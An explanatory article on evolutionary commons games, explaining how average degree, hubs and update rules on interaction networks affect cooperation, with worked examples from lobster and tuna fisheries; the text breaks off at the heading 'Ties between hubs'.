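# How Network Hubs and Average Degree Affect Cooperation in Evolutionary Commons Games

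## Commons games and interaction networks: the basic terms

Evolutionary commons games are mathematical models of people who share a resource, such as a fishing ground, and who change how much they take from it by comparing themselves with others. In many of these models, a network determines who can compare themselves with whom. Researchers have paid particular attention to the average number of ties per person, called the average degree, and to hubs, which are people with far more ties than the rest. Both affect how many people hold back and can determine whether the resource survives.

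Lobster fishing off Northumberland, in north-east England, provides an example of such a network. Turner, Polunin and Stead (2014), in *Social networks and fishers' behavior*, interviewed 41 skippers at four ports and asked them with whom they shared information about catches and fishing spots. Skippers averaged 2.8 ties on Holy Island, which had the smallest of the four fleets, and 1.3 at Seahouses. Information was also shared less evenly at Seahouses, where a few skippers received much of it, than at Amble. Skippers commonly passed information to people they thought successful, and fewer than a third of the ties ran in both directions.

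Turner and colleagues mapped who talks to whom but did not measure whether fishers copied each other's way of fishing. Some evidence from Hawaii suggests that behaviour does follow such ties. In *Social networks and environmental outcomes*, Barnes, Lynham and colleagues (2016) mapped information sharing among 159 tuna fishers, whose ties ran mostly within their own ethnic group, and compared their accidental shark catches. Two fishers had most of their ties to a group whose shark catch differed from that of their own ethnic group, and both had catch rates like those of their contacts. Two fishers are a very small sample, but the pattern is the one the models assume.

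Suppose every skipper occasionally compares his earnings with those of one of his contacts and, if the contact earns more, copies how he fishes. A skipper who sets too many pots earns more this season. Will overfishing spread along the ties until the lobsters are gone? Does it matter whether each skipper has two contacts or twenty, or whether everybody is watching the same successful boat?

### Giving to a public good and taking from a common pool

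Game theorists call a player who contributes to a shared good, or takes little from it, a cooperator. A defector contributes nothing or takes a lot. The definitions cover both contributing and taking because there are two kinds of shared good. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), a Nobel lecture on how communities govern what they share, sorts goods by how hard it is to keep people out and by how much one person's use leaves for others. Public goods, such as weather forecasts and national defence, are hard to keep people out of, and one more user takes nothing away from the others. Common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater basins, are just as hard to keep people out of, but one person's use leaves less for others, since a lobster caught by one skipper can't be caught by another.

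Players in a public goods game choose whether to give, while players in a common-pool resource game choose how much to take. Researchers often treat the two as one problem, which Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006) criticise in *The Role of Rivalry*. They had people play both games, with the same best joint outcome in each but different Nash equilibria (states in which nobody gains by changing behaviour alone). In both games, players began close to the joint optimum and soon moved to that game's equilibrium. The distinction matters for networks because much of the theory concerns giving, so applying its results to a fishery assumes that taking less works the same way.

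### A public goods game with five players

In the standard public goods game, five players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by 3 and divided equally among all five, whether or not they contributed. Each unit contributed therefore returns 0.6 units to every player, including the contributor. The group gains 2 units in total, but the contributor loses 0.4.

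| Contributors among the other four | Payoff if you contribute | Payoff if you do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns 0.4 more by keeping the unit. If all five keep it, they earn nothing, whereas they would earn 2 each if they all contributed. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) give the general formula in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*. With multiplier $r$, group size $G$ and $N_C$ contributors in the group, a contributor of 1 unit earns $rN_C/G - 1$ and a defector earns $rN_C/G$. The dilemma exists when $r$ is between 1 and $G$. Above $G$, a player gets back more than 1 unit from their own contribution, and below 1, the group gets back less than it contributes.

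The common-pool version has the same structure with the sign reversed. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, write the payoff of a user whose extraction effort is $x_i$ as $x_i \cdot AP(X) - c x_i$. Here $c$ is the cost of a unit of effort and $AP(X)$ is what a unit of effort brings in, which falls as the total effort $X$ of all users rises. A skipper who sets another pot keeps that pot's whole catch but bears only $1/N$ of the resulting drop in everyone's catch per pot. Amble had 17 active skippers, so if the stock were theirs alone, that fraction would be about 6 per cent.

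Many of the best-known network results concern a simpler game with two players. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) defines the donation game as one in which a cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give the other player a larger benefit $b$. Two cooperators earn $b-c$ each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns $b$ and the cooperator earns $-c$. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma. The ratio $b/c$ measures how worthwhile cooperation is, and in some network models cooperators prevail only if it exceeds a threshold that depends on the average number of ties per player.

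### Why defectors take over when everyone mixes

Classical game theory works out what perfectly rational players would choose. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth, describes evolutionary game theory as a way to avoid assuming perfect rationality. Players follow strategies without having to calculate an equilibrium, and the more successful strategies become more common, either because successful animals leave more offspring or because people imitate success.

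The simplest setting is a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If $x$ is the fraction of cooperators, and $W_C$ and $W_D$ are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, then the replicator equation gives the rate at which $x$ changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,[W_C(x) - W_D(x)]$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ appears because imitation changes the mix of strategies only when a cooperator and a defector meet. Whether $x$ rises or falls depends only on the sign of the bracket.

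In the five-player game, a player's four partners include $4x$ contributors on average, so a defector expects $0.6 \times 4x = 2.4x$ and a cooperator expects $2.4x - 0.4$. A cooperator therefore always expects 0.4 less. In a population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, fewer than 2 per cent still cooperate after ten units of time. The average payoff is $2x$, so it falls from 1 to almost 0, even though defectors always do better than the cooperators around them.

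A harvesting game has similar dynamics, except that the speed of change depends on the size of the stock. *Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources*, a 2023 paper on a resource that users harvest at a high or a low rate, derives $dx/dt = -wR\,x(1-x)$, where $R$ is the size of the stock and $w$ is a "greed" parameter for how strongly users prefer the larger harvest. When $w$ is positive, cooperators decline, but more slowly as the resource runs out, because a greedy harvest from a nearly depleted stock is hardly bigger than a modest one.

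The calculation depends on random mixing. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, note that when each contribution adds the same amount to the good, as in the five-player game, cooperation requires assortment, meaning that cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. The table shows how much assortment can matter, since a contributor among four other contributors earns 2.0 and a defector among four other defectors earns nothing.

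A network can produce assortment without anyone intending it. If players meet and copy only their neighbours, people close to a cooperator tend to become cooperators too, and clusters form. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic case, a square grid on which cooperators inside a compact cluster have no defecting neighbours and so escape exploitation. This advantage is called network reciprocity. Cooperators at the edge of the cluster are still exposed to defectors, and what happens there determines whether the cluster grows or shrinks.

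### Degree, hubs and four test networks

A network consists of players and the ties between them. A player's degree is their number of ties, and the average degree is the mean over all players. When ties run both ways, as in most of the models, a network with $N$ players and $L$ ties has average degree $2L/N$, because each tie adds one to the degree of both players it connects. The Northumberland figures are based on one-way reports of sharing, so they are not directly comparable. A hub is a player whose degree is far above the average, and degree heterogeneity is how much degrees differ between players.

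Average degree and heterogeneity can vary independently. If ten skippers form a ring, each in touch with the two beside him, there are ten ties and the average degree is 2. If nine of them are instead tied to the tenth, and two of the nine are also tied to each other, there are still ten ties and the average degree is still 2, but one skipper has nine contacts and seven have just one. A player at a randomly chosen end of a random tie has 2 ties in the ring and 4.8 on average in the other network. Hubs therefore have an influence out of proportion to their number when players learn by observing their neighbours, because many of the neighbours they observe are hubs.

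Modellers mostly test their ideas on four kinds of network. For each, the table gives what to expect at an average degree of 4.

| Network | Construction | Degrees at average 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Everyone has the same number of neighbours, as on a ring or a square grid | Exactly 4 |
| Erdős–Rényi (random) | Every pair of players has the same small probability of a tie | Mostly 1 to 8; rarely above 15 among 10,000 players |
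| Barabási–Albert (scale-free) | Players join one by one, and each newcomer forms two ties, preferably with players who already have many | Mostly 2 to 4, but the biggest hub among 10,000 players has around 200 |
| Watts–Strogatz (small-world) | A ring in which everyone has 4 neighbours, with one end of a few ties moved to a random player | Mostly 3 to 5 |

Only the Barabási–Albert network has real hubs. It is called "scale-free" because it has no typical degree. The share of players with $k$ ties falls off slowly, roughly as $1/k^3$, so a few players have very many ties. In the small-world network, players have nearly equal degrees and their neighbours are often tied to each other, while the few moved ties provide shortcuts across the whole population. This network helps separate the effect of shortcuts from the effect of hubs.

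A modeller can isolate the effect of hubs by keeping the average degree fixed and changing the type of network, or isolate the effect of average degree by keeping the type of network and adding ties. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) takes the first approach, running a common-pool game on random, scale-free and small-world networks that all have an average degree of 4. Its tie probability for the random network is 0.0816, or 4 out of 49 possible contacts, which corresponds to a population of 50. The biggest hub in a scale-free network of that size has only about 14 ties, so a simulation this small is a weak test of how hubs affect cooperation.

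### Update rules

An update rule specifies how players change strategy. In a common one, the Fermi rule, a player compares payoffs with a random neighbour and copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[(P_{\text{own}} - P_{\text{neighbour}})/K]}$$

where $K$ is the amount of noise. Say the neighbour earns 1 unit more. With $K = 0.1$ the player almost certainly copies, with $K = 0.5$ the probability is 0.88, and with $K = 10$ it is 0.52, little better than a coin toss. The last case illustrates weak selection, the assumption that payoffs influence the spread of strategies only slightly, which makes many models solvable on paper. Under another common rule, death–birth updating, a random player drops out and the neighbours compete for the vacant place, with better odds for those who earn more. The earnings of the player who dropped out play no part, and that small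 difference can change which strategy wins.

Some rules involve no copying. In the model from *Modelling co-evolution of resource feedback and social network dynamics in human-environmental systems* (Saeedian, Tu and colleagues, 2024), users tend towards restraint when the resource is scarce and towards heavy extraction when it is plentiful. This is a form of resource feedback, in which the state of the resource influences choices that in turn change the resource.

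Modellers also have to decide whether a player's payoff is accumulated over all ties or averaged per tie. Take a donation game with benefit $b = 3$ and cost $c = 1$, and two cooperators, a hub with 40 neighbours and a player with 4, each with half of their neighbours cooperating. The hub receives 60 and gives up 40, for an accumulated payoff of 20, while the other player accumulates 2. The hub looks ten times as successful if players compare accumulated payoffs, but has no advantage if they compare averaged payoffs, since both earn 0.5 per tie. *Social Physics* (2026) lists payoff definitions and updating rules among the reasons why the shape of a network does not by itself guarantee a good outcome. Nearly all models also simplify by giving every player the same decision rule. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026) argues that researchers have studied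 unequal degrees at length but largely neglected differences in how players decide.

### The fraction of cooperators and the state of the resource

Most studies report the fraction of cooperators, $x$, which is the number of cooperators divided by the number of players. They measure it once the simulation has run long enough for $x$ to settle. For grids, Perc and colleagues recommend between 10,000 and a million rounds, where a round gives each player one chance, on average, to pass on a strategy. In the five-player game, $x$ summarizes the outcome almost completely because the average payoff is $2x$.

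The fate of a resource that regrows depends on how much people take in total compared with how fast it recovers. Saeedian and colleagues let the stock grow at a natural rate of 1 and, in their main runs, set the extraction rate at 0.9 if everyone cooperates and 1.9 if everyone defects. With a fraction $x$ of cooperators the extraction rate is $1.9 - x$. The stock can last only if this is below 1, which takes more than 90 per cent cooperators, so it dies out even at 85 per cent. Their simulations did end in depleted states in which more than 70 per cent of users were cooperators. A stock can also survive with no cooperators if defectors extract slowly enough. At an extraction rate of 0.8, for example, it would settle at a fifth of its natural size.

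## Average degree: why fewer neighbours can favour cooperators

Cooperators in a network can survive by forming clusters, and how well this works depends on how many neighbours each player has. Martin Nowak and Robert May studied clusters on a square grid in their 1992 paper *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*. Nowak's textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics* describes rules of this kind, in which each cell holds one player, who plays against the players in the eight surrounding cells. The cell then goes to the highest scorer among its owner and the owner's neighbours. The rules involve no chance, so one can work out by hand what happens to a cluster.

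### How a cluster grows or shrinks

Suppose that in a donation game, a cooperator helps each of its eight neighbours at a cost of 1 per neighbour. A lone cooperator scores −8 while each of its neighbours scores $b$, so the cooperator disappears in the next round. A three-by-three block of cooperators has a better chance because its members help each other. The table gives the scores in and around such a block for three values of $b$.

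| Player | Cooperating neighbours | $b = 5$ | $b = 3$ | $b = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator in the centre | 8 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| Cooperator in the middle of a side | 5 | 17 | 7 | −0.5 |
| Cooperator at a corner | 3 | 7 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Defector facing the middle of a side | 3 | 15 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Defector facing the end of a side | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Defector touching only a corner | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |

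With $b = 5$, the defector facing the middle of a side scores 15 and the cooperator next to it scores 17, so the defector switches to cooperation. The defectors on either side of it also touch that cooperator and switch. Defectors who touch only a corner stay as they are, because their best-scoring neighbour is a defector with 10. The centre cooperator has the highest score and the other eight all touch it, so all nine keep cooperating. The block therefore grows from 9 players to 21 in one round.

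With $b = 3$, nobody switches strategy, so the block of cooperators stays as it is. With $b = 1.5$, the eight outer cooperators each have a defecting neighbour who scores more than the centre cooperator, so they defect, and the centre cooperator defects one round later.

Along a long straight edge, each cooperator earns $5b - 8c$ and the defector opposite earns $3b$, so the edge advances if $b/c$ is above 4. EvoLudo, Christoph Hauert's collection of interactive tutorials, gives a rough limit for the survival of clusters under such rules, which is also 4 for the donation game. Noise makes survival harder. According to EvoLudo, clusters expand along straight edges but are vulnerable at corners and along ragged edges. This matches the example, where the block grew everywhere except at its corners.

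### The rule that b/c must exceed k

A grid is a special network, and people do not always copy the best performer they can see. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, looked for a condition that would hold on many networks when copying involves chance. They placed one cooperator at random in a population of $N$ players, with everyone else defecting. Under death–birth updating, when a player dies, each neighbour's chance of filling the vacant place is proportional to its fitness, $1 - w + wP$. Here $P$ is the neighbour's accumulated payoff and $w$ is the strength of selection, which is assumed to be weak.

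In such a model, the population eventually consists only of cooperators or only of defectors. If payoffs had no influence, each player would be equally likely to be the one whose strategy takes over, so the lone cooperator's chance would be $1/N$. Selection favours cooperators if their chance is higher than that. In a large population where everyone has $k$ neighbours, this happens when

$$\frac{b}{c} > k$$

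To see where $k$ comes from, consider a cooperator and a defector who are competing for the same vacant place. Each has $k - 1$ other neighbours. Let $q_{C|C}$ be the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and $q_{C|D}$ the probability that a defector's neighbour does. The cooperator pays $c$ for all $k$ neighbours, so the difference between their payoffs is

$$P_C - P_D = b\,(k-1)\,(q_{C|C} - q_{C|D}) - ck$$

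Whatever the two received from the player who dropped out was the same for both, so it cancels.

What remains is to find how much more often cooperators have cooperating neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, a method that tracks how common each kind of tied pair is and estimates all larger patterns from the pairs. Copying creates pairs of like players, because someone who has just adopted cooperation has at least one cooperating neighbour, the one they copied. Later changes around them wear this likeness away. In the calculation, the change in the number of cooperating pairs is proportional to $1 - (k-1)(q_{C|C} - q_{C|D})$. Under weak selection this reaches zero long before the overall fraction of cooperators has changed much. From then on,

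$$(k-1)\,(q_{C|C} - q_{C|D}) = 1$$

On average, a cooperator has exactly one more cooperator among its other $k - 1$ neighbours than a defector has, whatever the degree or the overall fraction of cooperators. Clustering therefore gives a cooperator one extra benefit $b$, but the cooperator incurs a cost $c$ for each of its $k$ neighbours. The payoff difference is $b - ck$, which is positive if $b/c$ exceeds $k$.

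The same calculation shows that assortment weakens as players have more neighbours. If one player in ten cooperates, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.4 when everyone has 4 neighbours, but only 0.2 when everyone has 10. In a well-mixed population, the probability would be 0.1.

Pair approximation is exact only on infinite branching networks without loops, so Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule $b/c > k$ with a million simulation runs for each setting. They used rings, grids and random networks, including scale-free ones, with average degrees from 2 to 10. The simulations suggested that the rule is necessary but not quite sufficient. They matched it better with 500 players than with 100, and least well on networks with unequal degrees and an average degree of 10. In *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, Chen (2011) later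 proved the rule for large regular networks, starting from any number of randomly placed cooperators.

Even when a network favours cooperators, their advantage can be small. With 100 players, 4 neighbours each, $b = 5$, $c = 1$ and $w = 0.01$, Chen's formula gives a lone cooperator about a 1.3 per cent chance of taking over, instead of 1 per cent, so almost 99 in 100 still disappear. The threshold marks where this chance passes $1/N$, but not how fast it rises beyond that point, so comparing two networks takes more than their thresholds. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) found this for two populations of 50 with unequal degrees.

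### Other update rules

Death–birth updating is like a skipper reconsidering how he fishes by looking only at what his contacts earn. If he also counts his own earnings and may decide to change nothing, the rule is imitation updating, and the threshold rises to $k + 2$. Defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators there, so they are less likely to switch once their own earnings count. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that imitation is the same as death–birth updating on a network in which every player is also tied to itself. Both ends of that tie are at the same player, so it adds 2 to the degree.

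Birth–death updating reverses the order. Players who earn more are more likely to pass on their strategy, which replaces that of a random neighbour. Among fishers, this would be a successful skipper persuading one of his contacts to fish as he does. Cooperators then cannot beat the $1/N$ benchmark on a regular network, however large $b/c$ is, because the competitors are now direct neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector among the other $k - 1$, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits, and only the cooperator bears the cost.

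Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, explain the difference by who loses when a player helps a neighbour. The neighbour passes on its strategy more often and so displaces someone. Under birth–death updating it displaces one of its own neighbours, which include the helper. Under death–birth updating the losers are its neighbours' neighbours, who resemble the helper less. For birth–death updating, they give the total effect of cooperating as $-b - c(N-1)$, which does not depend on the network and is the same as for a well-mixed population.

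### Small populations

The threshold $k$ is accurate only if the population is much larger than the number of neighbours. For a finite regular network with death–birth updating, the exact condition is

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{k(N-2)}{N-2k}$$

Taylor and colleagues derived it for highly symmetric networks, and Chen's proof covers all regular networks. Chen also gives the exact condition for imitation. The table shows both conditions for 100 players.

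| Neighbours per player | Death–birth, very large population | Death–birth, 100 players | Imitation, very large population | Imitation, 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.04 | 4 | 4.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.26 | 6 | 6.56 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.25 | 12 | 15.10 |
| 20 | 20 | 32.67 | 22 | 37.21 |
| 50 | 50 | No ratio is enough | 52 | No ratio is enough |

At 4 neighbours the correction hardly matters, but at 20 it raises the threshold by more than half. From 50 neighbours upwards, which is half the population, the denominator is zero or negative and cooperators cannot gain an advantage. Taylor and colleagues tested the formula with simulations of 6 to 20 players who had 3 neighbours each. It accurately predicted when selection favoured cooperators, even though cooperating cost up to a tenth of a player's baseline fitness.

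Groups that share a resource are often about this size. If the 17 skippers at Amble played a donation game in which everyone had 4 contacts, the threshold would be 6.7. With 8 contacts each it would be 120, and with 10 no benefit-to-cost ratio would be high enough to favour cooperation.

The formula assumes that cooperators start in random positions. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) considers a network of 8 players with 4 neighbours each, where the formula rules cooperation out. Selection never favours a lone cooperator there, but can favour cooperators who start in certain other arrangements.

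### A condition for any network

Most networks are not regular. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact condition for selection to favour cooperation on every network, under death–birth updating and weak selection, with payoffs averaged over ties. The method traces strategies back in time. Each player copied its strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from another, so the trail is a random walk that follows a random tie at each step. The trails of two players eventually meet at a common source. The longer this takes on average, the longer the two players spend with different strategies.

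Let $t_1$ be the average time until two walkers meet if they start at the two ends of a tie. Let $t_2$ and $t_3$ be the times if they start at the two ends of a random walk of two steps and of three steps. Selection favours cooperators if

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{t_2}{t_3 - t_1}$$

provided that $t_3$ is greater than $t_1$. The three distances follow from how death–birth updating works. A cooperator's competitors for a vacant place are two steps away from it, on the far side of the vacancy, and the competitors' own neighbours are three steps away. So $t_3 - t_1$ measures how much more often a cooperator has cooperating neighbours than its competitor has, and $t_2$ measures how much more often the cooperator bears the cost.

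For regular networks, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the three times as $t_1 = N - 1$, $t_2 = N - 2$ and $t_3 = N + N/k - 3$. The second is smaller than the first because a two-step walk sometimes ends where it began, and then the walkers have already met. With 100 players and 4 neighbours each, the times are 99, 98 and 122, so the threshold $t_2/(t_3 - t_1)$ is 98/23, or 4.26 as before. With 10 neighbours, $t_3$ falls to 107 and the threshold rises to 98/8, or 12.25. With 50 neighbours, $t_3$ is 99, the same as $t_1$. Players three steps apart are then as alike as direct neighbours, and a cooperator's neighbourhood is no better than its competitor's.

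Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. In 71 per cent of them, selection favoured cooperators if the ratio of benefit to cost was high enough, and that ratio always had to exceed the average degree. Cooperation became harder as the average degree rose, and eventually impossible. But thresholds varied widely among networks with the same average degree, and in very small networks they could differ even between two with identical lists of degrees. Part of the variation comes from unequal degrees. *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks* (Konno, 2010) accounts for these by replacing the average degree with the average degree of a player's neighbours.

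The strength of ties also matters. Suppose each player has ten neighbours in a very large population. If all ties are equal, the threshold is 10. If one tie counts nine times as much as each other tie, both for interacting and for copying, the formula of Allen and colleagues gives a threshold of 3.6. As the strong tie grows stronger, the threshold approaches 1, where cooperation can spread whenever its benefit exceeds its cost. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) uses the term "effective degree" for the number of neighbours that counts once ties differ in strength. A skipper with twenty acquaintances and one close partner may therefore be in a better position to cooperate than his number of contacts suggests.

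Researchers still use the random-walk method. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) applies it to games that change as play goes on.

### When payoffs matter more

All these thresholds assume weak selection. Allen and colleagues found in simulations that their threshold remained accurate when cooperating cost 2.5 per cent of a player's fitness. When payoffs have more influence, fewer neighbours are not always better. *Effects of average degree on cooperation in networked evolutionary game* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2006) reports simulations of the prisoner's dilemma on random, small-world and scale-free networks. On all three, the fraction of cooperators was highest at an intermediate average degree.

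The grid rule from the beginning of this section suggests one reason. When each place goes to the highest scorer, a defector at the edge of a cluster compares its score with that of the cooperator beside it. On a ring, where everyone has 2 neighbours, the last cooperator in a row earns $b - 2c$ and the defector beside it earns $b$, so the row never grows. On a grid with 4 neighbours each, a cooperator on a straight edge earns $3b - 4c$ against the defector's $b$, so the edge advances if $b/c$ is above 2. With 8 neighbours the threshold is 4, and if everyone is connected to everyone, defectors always win. Under this rule, 4 neighbours are therefore better for cooperators than 2 or 8. Under death–birth updating, however, the ring has the lowest threshold of the regular networks, because the earnings of the defector who drops out do not count. A very sparse random network may also break into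 separate pieces, between which cooperation cannot spread.

Erovenko and Broom (2024) let players move around a network and play a public goods game with those they met. The type of network made a difference only when the average degree was small. Once the average degree was high enough, the outcome was the same as when everyone had a tie to everyone else.

### The snowdrift exception

The advantage of clustering also depends on the game. In the snowdrift game, also known as the hawk-dove game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. If either of them shovels, both get home, which is worth $b$ to each. A driver who shovels alone bears the whole cost $c$, and two who shovel together split it equally. Each driver does best by staying in the car if the other shovels, and by shovelling if the other doesn't. Cooperators, the drivers who shovel, therefore persist even in a well-mixed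 population. With $b = 1.1$ and $c = 1$, the replicator equation settles at one cooperator in six.

Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that a network often reduces cooperation in this game. EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, a companion to their paper, reports that a grid promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but inhibits it in the snowdrift game. A lone cooperator surrounded by eight defectors shows why. With the same $b$ and $c$, it earns 0.1 from each neighbour, 0.8 in total, while each neighbour earns 1.1 from it. If each cell goes to the highest scorer, the cooperator disappears. In a large well-mixed population it would spread, because most defectors would never meet it and would earn nothing.

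The reversal is not universal, however. Under death–birth updating and weak selection, the general formula from Ohtsuki and colleagues implies that fewer neighbours help cooperators in the snowdrift game too. Cooperators are more likely than defectors to take over if $b/c$ exceeds 1.5 when everyone has very many neighbours, but a ratio of 1.1 is enough when everyone has 4.

### Who receives the benefit

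The rule $b/c > k$ assumes that a cooperator's benefits go only to its neighbours, as in a donation game on a network. Clusters favour cooperators because those inside them receive help that defectors further away do not. But if a skipper leaves a lobster in the sea, any boat that fishes the same stock can catch it, even if the two skippers have never spoken.

Allen and colleagues also derived a condition for cases in which one network determines who benefits and another determines who copies whom. Suppose players copy only their neighbours, but every cooperator's benefit is shared equally among all the other players. The condition for selection to favour cooperators then becomes

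$$-c\,t_2 - \frac{b\,t_2}{N-1} > 0$$

which is impossible when $b$ and $c$ are positive. Clusters still form, since people still copy those around them, but a defector on the far side of the network gains as much from a cluster as its members do. Cooperators are then at a disadvantage whatever the average degree.

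## Hubs in two-player games: when they spread cooperation and when they do not

The rule that $b/c$ must exceed $k$ applies to networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Many real networks, such as the one at Seahouses, have hubs. Researchers have disagreed for about twenty years over whether hubs help or harm cooperators, mostly because their models differ in how players earn and whom they copy.

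In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* that cooperators do much better on scale-free networks than on regular ones. They used a simplified prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns the temptation $T$, between 1 and 2, and the cooperator earns nothing. A player who faces a defector therefore loses nothing by cooperating, whereas in the donation game the player would lose $c$.

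In each round, players play with all their neighbours and add up the payoffs. Each player then picks a random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{P_{\text{neighbour}} - P_{\text{own}}}{T\,k_{\max}}$$

where $k_{\max}$ is the larger of the two players' degrees. Dividing by it keeps the probability from exceeding 1. At the start, half of the players cooperate, in random positions.

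Later simulations of this game have mostly kept the average degree at about 4 and used between 1,000 and 50,000 players. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, found that cooperators dominated Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 players at every temptation $T$ between 1 and 2. On regular networks, cooperators almost die out once $T$ exceeds about 1.2, and random networks lie in between. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, used 4,000 players and at least 1,000 runs per setting. They found that even the slightly unequal degrees of a random network raise cooperation compared with networks where all degrees are equal.

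### Two linked hubs

A small example shows why hubs can favour cooperators. Let $T$ be 1.5, and suppose a cooperating hub is tied to a defecting hub. Each hub also has 40 neighbours with three ties each, and half of these neighbours cooperate at the start.

| Situation | Cooperating hub earns | Defecting hub earns |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each hub's small neighbours cooperate | 20 | 31.5 |
| All small neighbours have copied their own hub | 40 | 1.5 |

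The defecting hub earns more at first, so the cooperating hub might copy it. That is unlikely to happen quickly, because the cooperating hub looks at only one of its 41 neighbours per round. Even if it picks the other hub, it copies it with probability 0.19.

The small neighbours switch much sooner. A cooperator next to the defecting hub picks the hub in one round out of three and then copies it with a probability of about one half. Each neighbour who does this lowers the defecting hub's income by 1.5 per round, because defectors earn nothing from each other. Each neighbour who copies the cooperating hub raises that hub's income by 1. After about three rounds the cooperating hub earns more, and the gap keeps widening.

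In the end, the defecting hub earns only the 1.5 it takes from the cooperating hub. When it compares itself with that hub, it switches to cooperation with probability 0.63. It makes this comparison in only one round out of 41, so the switch takes about 65 rounds on average.

The converted hub at first earns only 1, from the other hub, while a small neighbour that still defects earns at least 1.5. But the copying rule divides the difference in earnings by the hub's 41 ties, so when the hub compares itself with a neighbour that earns 1.5, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of going back to defecting. Once one small neighbour also cooperates, the hub earns 2 and the others start to copy it.

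Szolnoki and colleagues observed this sequence in a simulation with $T = 1.5$. The last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 rounds. Its neighbours then did the same, and the fraction of cooperators in the whole network rose rapidly.

A hub's position therefore helps either strategy at the start. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, show this with a calculation that ignores clusters. Suppose that the same share $q$ of everyone's neighbours cooperates. A cooperator with $k'$ ties earns $qk'$ and a defector with $k$ ties earns $Tqk$, so the cooperator earns more only if

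$$k' > Tk$$

In a regular network this never happens, and cooperators can survive only by clustering. With $T = 1.5$, a cooperator with 13 ties earns more than any defector with 8 or fewer, but a defector with 13 ties earns more than any cooperator with up to 19. The cooperating hub wins in the long run because neighbors who copy it raise its payoff, whereas those who copy a defecting hub lower that hub's payoff.

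If this explanation is right, cooperators should end up in the best-connected positions, and in the simulations they do. On Barabási–Albert networks, the players who never stop cooperating form a single connected cluster that always includes the hubs. Poncela and colleagues found that players with many ties were also the most likely to cooperate on scale-free networks with random wiring.

### Starting conditions and absent hubs

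Cooperating hubs can attract followers only if some hubs cooperate to begin with. Poncela and colleagues varied the initial share of cooperators. On random networks, cooperators died out at higher temptations unless that share was above a threshold. On Barabási–Albert networks, some cooperation survived from any starting share at temptations where the two strategies could coexist, but the final level of cooperation depended more on the starting share than it did on random networks.

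*From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) describes how network structure changes the game a population appears to play as a whole, even though each pair of neighbours plays a prisoner's dilemma. When all players have the same degree, the population behaves as if it were playing a snowdrift game, in which cooperators and defectors coexist. When degrees are very unequal, it behaves as if it were playing a coordination game, in which a strategy tends to spread once enough players have adopted it. Hubs can therefore lock in defection as well as cooperation. According to *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* (Pinheiro and Hartmann, 2017), large networks need a minimum of degree heterogeneity for cooperation to succeed, but the best level is between the extremes.

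Hubs also need to keep earning payoffs to sustain cooperation. In *From degree-correlated to payoff-correlated activity for an optimal resolution of social dilemmas*, Aleta, Meloni and colleagues (2016) let players sit out some rounds on scale-free networks of 10,000 players. Each player took part with a probability proportional to its degree, so only the biggest hub always played, and many lesser hubs were often absent. An absent player earned nothing in that round, so it could copy any neighbour who earned something, including a defector. At $T = 2.1$, the fraction of cooperators repeatedly collapsed and took a long time to recover. The same rule caused no sudden collapses on random networks, which have no hubs.

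### Ties between hubs

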